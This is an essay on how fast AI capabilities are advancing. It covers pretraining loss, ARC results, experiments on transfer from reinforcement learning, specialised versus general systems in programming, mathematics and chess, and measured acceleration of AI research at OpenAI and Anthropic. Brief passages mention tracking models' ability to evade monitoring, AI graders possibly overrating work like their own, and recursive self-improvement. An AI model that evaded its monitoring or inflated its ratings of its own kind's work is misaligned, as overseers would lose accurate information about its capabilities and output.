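Pretraining loss measures progress without requiring a choice of test tasks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the history of this loss for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had already published the same for its own. In both histories, loss falls over time. Loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning,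 in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

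GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but their capability scores differed by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but its capability score was 12 points below o3's. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss when predicting text, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

These figures help explain the acceleration of 2024. Text prediction, which is about as broad an ability as anyone can measure in a language model, hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3. The extra capability came from later training, which developers applied most heavily to tasks with checkable answers. That fits the view that particular skills sped up more than general intelligence did. It does not prove that view, because practice at mathematics might also improve a model's reasoning about other things, and the index depends too much on mathematics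 and programming to settle the question.

Kaplan was considering whether companies could use loss to limit the pace of development, as OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed. A limit on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning and might push companies to rely more on that method. Anthropic plans to track several measures instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress in overall capability had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026).

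### Unfamiliar tasks

The ARC benchmarks come closer to testing general intelligence, because their problems are meant to be new to the system being tested. In the first version, which Chollet introduced in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of the puzzles in 2024. That December, a preview of o3 solved 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with far more computing power.

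Chollet's team released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The leading models at the time scored below 5 per cent, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85 per cent. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People could complete all of the games, but the leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch.

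The jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that training in reasoning helped with more than mathematics and programming. However, o3's training included some of ARC's public puzzles, so the style of the test puzzles was not entirely unfamiliar. Scores are low at each launch partly because the team builds each version around tasks that current models cannot do. Twice, models' scores have risen from a few per cent to over 75 per cent within about a year. The launch score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore evidence of a gap in March 2026, but a poor guide to how long the gap will last.

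AI has improved at a similar speed in other games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of attempts at its basic difficulty. At the end of that period, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It concluded that AI could not yet do its staff's jobs.

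### The fastest and slowest abilities

Most of these comparisons involve different models and different dates. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gives a cleaner one by scoring GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025, on the same ten abilities. These come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 represents a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

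| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Recall from long-term memory | 4 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |

The equal weights are as arbitrary as any others, so the rise from 27 to 57 does not mean that general intelligence doubled. The separate rows are more useful because they show that seven of the ten abilities improved. That is much broader progress than in air combat, where everything except flying stayed at zero. But the other three abilities did not improve, while mathematics went from 4 points to the maximum. Over the same period, the time horizon on METR's software tasks grew about sixtyfold, from 3.5 to 214 minutes.

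The points for different abilities have no common unit, so they cannot show how many times faster mathematics improved than vision. The score for storing memories did not change, and this would be true on any scale, so the contrast with mathematics does not depend on the choice of units. It may still depend on the test, because a model can improve by too little to raise its score above zero. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so the table is evidence about how abilities grew up to 2025, not about what the best models now lack.

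For a job that needs all ten abilities, the lowest scores may matter more than the average. METR makes the same point about AI research, where the date of full automation will probably depend on when AI acquires the last skills it needs.

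## Experiments on transfer, and general systems against specialised ones

Test scores can rise together just because developers improve several abilities at once. To find out whether one ability helps another, researchers can train a copy of a model on a single skill and test it on others. If training in mathematics also improves programming and conversation, heavy training in a few areas could raise general intelligence. Otherwise, the trained skills will improve faster than the rest.

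Trends are also not enough to determine whether general systems overtake specialised ones. If general systems do, developers may get the best results on a particular task by improving a general system.

### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first examined more than 20 published models trained to reason. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning improved more at those tasks than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. But the models also differed in size, data and design, so isolating the effect of the training method required a controlled experiment.

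Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The base model had been through little more than pretraining. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote solutions, and one copy learned to imitate those with correct final answers. For reinforcement learning, another copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

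| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Detecting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

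Reinforcement learning improved the scores on all twelve tests. Imitation improved the mathematics scores nearly as much, but lowered the scores in programming and on all four tests that need little reasoning. Both copies started from the same base model and trained on the same mathematics problems, so the difference comes from the training method, including the use of a larger model's solutions to train the imitation copy.

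Imitation also changed the model's habits more than reinforcement learning did. In one example, a user asked for a resignation email to a boss. The copy trained by imitation wrote 158 tokens (words or parts of words) that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. The 158 included "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are more useful for solving equations. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect bad habits more than lost knowledge.

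Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, this ratio was about 80 per cent on other reasoning tests and 29 per cent on tests that need little reasoning.

The first figure depends heavily on the planning test, where the original model scored only 10.7. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for the same model on this test. Their copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 66.1, close to Huan and colleagues' 65.4, so the two teams' results differ mainly in the original model's score. Replacing 10.7 with 54.3 reduces the calculated transfer from about 80 per cent to about 14 per cent. The improvement on other reasoning tests still looks real, but it is small compared with the improvement in mathematics.

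### Why the same training helps some tasks and harms others

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on nearly the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised both models' scores on most mathematics tests, but its effects outside mathematics differed between the two.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
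| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Contest programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on mathematics made Qwen better at science and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Transfer therefore depends on the model as well as on the two tasks, and reinforcement learning can also make a model lose existing skills.

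To explain this, Cheng and colleagues model problem-solving as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked in training more common. Suppose a model uses algebra on 50 per cent of attempts, tries every case on 30 per cent, and answers directly on 20 per cent. If algebra and trying every case work equally well on the training problems, and answering directly never works, long training removes direct answers. The other two strategies stay in the same ratio, rising to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. If the model approaches a new task in the same way, it will do better when the task needs algebra, but when the task needs a direct answer, its success rate will fall from as much as 20 per cent to zero.

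Some direct evidence supports this account. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training, and used another language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the later answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies could be new, or the original model could have used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

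Giving a model many attempts at each problem helps to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one. On AIME 2024, training raised Qwen's success on a single attempt from 16 to 33 per cent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90 to 83 per cent. This suggests that training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, although the fall was only two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, by contrast, a task the original model rarely solved, training raised success from 4 to 10 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent over 1,024 attempts.

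### Tasks without checkable answers

If reinforcement learning improved only tasks with checkable answers, AI could become superhuman at mathematics while barely improving at work that requires judgement. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far the gains spread by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, with the same optimisation method and 5,000 prompts each.

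One copy of the model was trained on mathematics, with a program rewarding correct final answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation. Its rewards came from a reward model, a separate network that had been trained on human preferences and scored each response without a reference answer.

| Test | Original model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
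| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training improved conversation. On AlpacaEval 2 it produced 45 per cent of the gain that conversation training produced, and on Arena-Hard 71 per cent. Transfer in the other direction was stronger. On MATH500, conversation training produced 93 per cent of the gain that mathematics training produced. Conversation training was less effective on the hardest competition problems, where the copy trained on mathematics scored 14.3 per cent and the copy trained on conversation scored 11.7 per cent.

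Training on more questions with checkable answers did not close the gap in conversational skill. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same base model on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

Changing only the reward also had little effect. A copy that practised mathematics with the reward model scored 34.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Large gains in conversation required both open-ended prompts and a reward that reflected more than the final answer.

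The number of prompts was equal, but the reward model added information it had learned from a large collection of human judgements. Another language model judged the conversations, and the scores depended on which model was used. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the two trained copies scored 8.9 and 21.9 on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 29.9 and 61.2, although their order stayed the same.

The original model was also poor at conversation, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to reply in a suitable form. Yin and colleagues largely ruled this out for mathematics, where reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 19.6 per cent and formatting errors were rare throughout. For conversation, they corrected the Arena-Hard scores for the length and formatting of replies. Most of the gap between the two trained copies remained, with scores of 62.8 and 77.0.

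These results count against the view that training with checkable answers improves performance only on tasks of that kind. They also suggest that such training would leave open-ended abilities behind. It is uncertain how well this applies to difficult judgements, such as which research project to pursue, because the experiment used small models and single replies.

### From office work to software, and from one game to another

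Transfer can also come from working habits that different jobs share. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software, rose by 5.8 percentage points.

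Ritchie and colleagues attribute this to four habits: choosing the right next step, gathering the necessary information, keeping the overall aim in view, and checking the result. For example, a model doing an office task might convert every software contract to a monthly cost and overlook an annual contract that renews next week. To avoid that mistake, it has to keep track of why it is comparing the contracts, and keeping track of the purpose is useful in programming too. After training, the model wrote shorter changes to the software, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled.

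The experiment compared the same model before and after training, but didn't compare it with a copy trained for as long on short, simple tasks. It therefore can't show that long office tasks were necessary for the gain, and Ritchie and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the result. Programs could also grade both kinds of work.

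Transfer is easier to find between similar tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks, which raised its scores on six other programming tests by 4.7 to 20 points. The largest gain was from one success to five on a test with 20 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain.

For models that use software tools, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found the same contrast between training methods as Huan and colleagues did. When moved to a new domain, a model trained by reinforcement learning kept 96 per cent of its accuracy, and one trained by imitation kept 72 per cent.

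Games show less transfer. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one visual game and tested them on others. The models improved mostly at the game they had trained on. Training on FrozenLake, where the player must cross a grid safely, made a model worse at 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles. This fits Cheng and colleagues' account, because a strategy that works in one game can be wrong in another. In single-step tasks, training on a broad category transferred better than training on a narrow one, so the variety of a developer's training tasks may matter as much as their number.

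### A specialised programmer against its successor

OpenAI compared specialised and general systems on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Its specialised entrant, o1-ioi, was based on o1, a general reasoning model. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI trained it further on programming problems with reinforcement learning and added a procedure designed by hand for the contest.

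The procedure divided each problem into its separately scored parts, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part. The procedure then ran the programs on test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. This scored 213 out of 600 points, about average for the human contestants. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156.

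OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model. The model made only 1,024 attempts at each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 396, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The specialised system had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to pass that threshold.

During training, o3 learned to do some of what the engineers had designed for o1-ioi. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs.

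Both systems had the same problems and the same limit of 50 submissions, but o3 had more training, including on newer data, and used a different method of generating and selecting programs. OpenAI also tested o3 after the contest, although it checked that the problems had not appeared in o3's training data. The result shows that a newer general model can beat an older specialised one, but not that generality caused the win. Testing that would require comparing o3 with a version of o3 specialised in the same way as o1-ioi.

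OpenAI's simulated contests on the programming website CodeForces show how much that treatment was worth.

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1,807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2,092 |
| The same, with the full hand-designed procedure | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and o3 was rated another 510 points higher, so specialisation closed about half the gap between o1 and o3. The gains of o3, the general model, also apply to tasks where the hand-designed procedure does not. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1.

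Specialisation has remained useful for models that start further behind. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated, grouped and ranked programs in a similar way to bring an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, to a gold-medal score on the 2025 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines specialised training with repeated correction of programs. Developers can specialise each new general model in this way, so the best system for a single contest may still be a specialised one, even if general models keep overtaking earlier specialised systems.

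### Mathematics olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems together scored 28 out of 42 in 2024, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory.

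AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. It wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and learned from the proofs that passed. People first had to translate the olympiad problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved its problem in 19 seconds, but some of the other problems took up to three days. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept training on variations of the problems during the contest.

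A year later, an advanced version of Google's general language model Gemini scored 35. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. A model from OpenAI also solved five of the six problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by the blogger Willison, said the model was not built specifically for the olympiad and used new general-purpose techniques for tasks that are hard to verify.

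The two years' results are not a controlled comparison, because the problems were different and the 2025 models benefited from another year of progress in language models. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the 2025 systems used or whether people had helped them.

The systems were also less different than the labels "specialised" and "general" suggest. AlphaProof contained a language model, and a version of Gemini had translated about a million problems to train AlphaProof. The 2025 Gemini model had extra training in proving theorems, access to a collection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach olympiad problems. General models without such preparation did much worse. Gizmodo reports that no publicly available model tested on the 2025 problems scored more than 13 points,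 while a bronze medal required 19.

The results do show that a system no longer needed formal language or several days to reach a gold-medal score. In July 2026, The Standard (2026) reported perfect scores for models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Only seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV.

Formal systems keep one advantage. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that a formal language can guarantee that a proof is correct, whereas someone has to check a proof in ordinary language. This is especially useful in training, because a system can learn from millions of its own proofs without a human marker.

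### An open problem in geometry

In May 2026 a general model solved a problem that had been open since 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a better grid that gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

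OpenAI (2026) describes how its model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. Because *δ* does not shrink as *n* grows, the new arrangements eventually have more pairs than Erdős's grid by any chosen factor. The proof replaces the number system behind Erdős's grid with more complicated ones from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that few people had expected to help.

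OpenAI says the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, equipped with a special procedure for searching through proofs, or aimed at this problem. It was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. This is strong evidence that a system can do original mathematics without being a mathematics specialist. It also fits Yudkowsky's idea that breadth includes combining domains, although both domains here belong to mathematics.

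No specialised system attempted the problem under the same conditions, so we can't conclude from the result that a general model is better for such work. A general-purpose model may also have been trained heavily on mathematics. Because OpenAI tried a collection of problems, we can't infer from this success how often the model solves problems of similar difficulty.

Other results from 2026 show that this one was not a fluke. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. They do not say how specialised each system was, so these results are better evidence of rapid progress in mathematics than of the value of generality.

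### Language models at chess

Chess is the clearest case in which specialised systems remain far ahead. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested some language models against an adjustable chess engine. The strongest of these, OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting, had an estimated Elo rating of 758, slightly above an average player's and far below a human master's. The specialised program Komodo was rated 2,600 points higher in 2016. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the gap would mean odds of about three million to one in Komodo's favour.

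A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better with help. In an experiment in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), it played 20 games against the engine Stockfish, limited to a strength of 2,200, and the final positions were about level on average. Gemini chose each move from a selection of good and bad ones supplied by Stockfish. A player that picked at random from such a selection did extremely badly against Stockfish at a strength of 1,320, so the experiment shows that Gemini could judge moves well. Its rating without this help might be much lower than 2,200. The strongest models of late 2026 may play better than either o3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

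The gap seems to come more from training than from the design of language models. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2,630, which is grandmaster level. In *ChessArena* (2025), Liu, He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on chess and brought its performance close to that of much larger general reasoning models. A language model can therefore become good at chess when trained for it, but the training that made general models strong at mathematics has not made them comparably strong at chess.

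Almost nothing was equal in these comparisons except the rules of chess. Developers had spent years improving the engines at this one game, and the engines could search a huge number of positions, while the language models had to choose moves without running a search program. This fairly tests unaided chess skill, but it leaves out the ability to use tools. A language model allowed to use a computer could play far better by running Stockfish.

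## Whether faster AI progress needs general ability

A language model that can run Stockfish can win at chess without being good at chess. Similarly, an AI system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at most other things could still produce better AI for other purposes. Chalmers's argument about a self-amplifying capacity requires only such a system. AI companies have begun to publish data on how much of their research AI does and whether their progress has sped up. The data suggest that progress has sped up, although the AI systems doing the research are still much better at some parts of it than at others.

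### The parts of AI research

Unlike simulated dogfighting, AI research requires more than one skill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI to divide it into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. A failure in any phase can delay the others.

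OpenAI used this scheme to sort the output of its coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Counting text understates planning, since a decision to drop a project takes a sentence and a program can take thousands of lines. Even so, OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

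Researchers hand over far more work to AI agents than they did at the start of the year. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day that a person worked. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, puts the figure at $2,400. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day. These figures measure effort, including agent runs that achieve nothing.

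There are some signs of results too. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. In August, each active experimenter ran more experiments than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, which would probably have led researchers to run more experiments even without agents.

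### Success rates at OpenAI

In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

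OpenAI's September report explains how the company made earlier estimates of this kind. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

That exclusion could matter a great deal. If agents attempt 100 tasks, 60 have a clear outcome, and 46 per cent of those 60 succeed, then about 28 tasks are known successes and the true number could be anything from 28 to 68. The uncertain tasks probably include much of the work that requires judgement. Researchers also choose what to delegate, presumably favouring tasks they expect an agent to manage, so a 46 per cent success rate on delegated tasks does not mean that agents do 46 per cent of the research. The sessions are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot check the classifier's labels against them.

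In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A success rate also does not translate directly into time saved. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails and none of it is usable, the person has to do the whole task after checking it, which takes three and a half hours in total.

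| Agent's success rate | Average human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 2.12 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% | 1.13 hours | 2.7 times |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 6 times |

On these invented but plausible figures, delegation helps a lot at the success rate for monitoring but barely at the rate for serving code. Even a perfect agent gives only a sixfold gain if a person still has to check everything, so the ability to judge results limits the value of being able to produce them.

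### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that doing so is not inevitable. In September 2026 it estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

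Anthropic obtained the 26 per cent by having its own models rate the work, and Claude worked under human supervision throughout. The models might overrate work like their own, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercise without the company's internal records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26 per cent was.

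In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who helped develop the time-horizon measure, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each person's research output. He adds that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

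In one common type of model, research output is the product of code and other work, each raised to a power equal to its importance. If both powers are a half, having eight times as much code and the same amount of other work produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If the power for code is a quarter, it produces only 1.7 times as much. A commenter on Kwa's essay gave a reason to expect a small gain: easier coding may let people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

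METR tried to measure Anthropic's progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

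They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| How METR estimated the change of pace | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
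| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased internal models make this reading much harder to defend.

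METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra pace, AI added about 0.7 of the 0.9 rise from 1 to 1.9, and progress without it would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

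Much of the evidence about AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take that finding largely on trust.

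METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report, finding that a staff survey on the use of the company's models provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such surveys inaccurately. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

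Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating that research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

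Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The acceleration may not compound, because a company can double its pace once by automating the parts of research that suit current systems, and the next doubling may depend on parts those systems are not suited to.

### When most of the work takes no time

Suppose a research project takes 90 days of writing code, fixing errors and monitoring experiments, and 10 days of choosing the idea, waiting for the main training run and judging the result. If AI makes the coding, fixing and monitoring instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days, so research goes at most ten times as fast. This is the same limit as in Thorstad's example of a computer program.

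More generally, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *f*, the work as a whole goes 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*f*) times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | If that work becomes 10 times as fast | If it becomes instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

A doubling of pace, like the one METR estimated, would require AI to speed up about 56 per cent of the work tenfold. Systems with no talent for choosing research projects could do that. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore good evidence that AI progress can speed up before AI has general ability, but weak evidence that the systems have acquired the missing skills.

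Those skills become more valuable as automation proceeds. Suppose the 10 days left in the example consist of 6 days of waiting for computers and 4 days of human judgement. Halving the time for judgement would have shortened the project from 100 days to 98 before automation, but now it would shorten it from 10 days to 8 and raise the pace by a quarter. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort. A company that starts with narrow research tools therefore gains more from broadening them as it automates more of its research.

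The example assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work, but researchers can change these amounts. When writing code takes almost no effort, they can try twenty variations on small models before starting one large training run. They then waste fewer large runs, so the limit of ten is too strict.

### Experiments as the bottleneck

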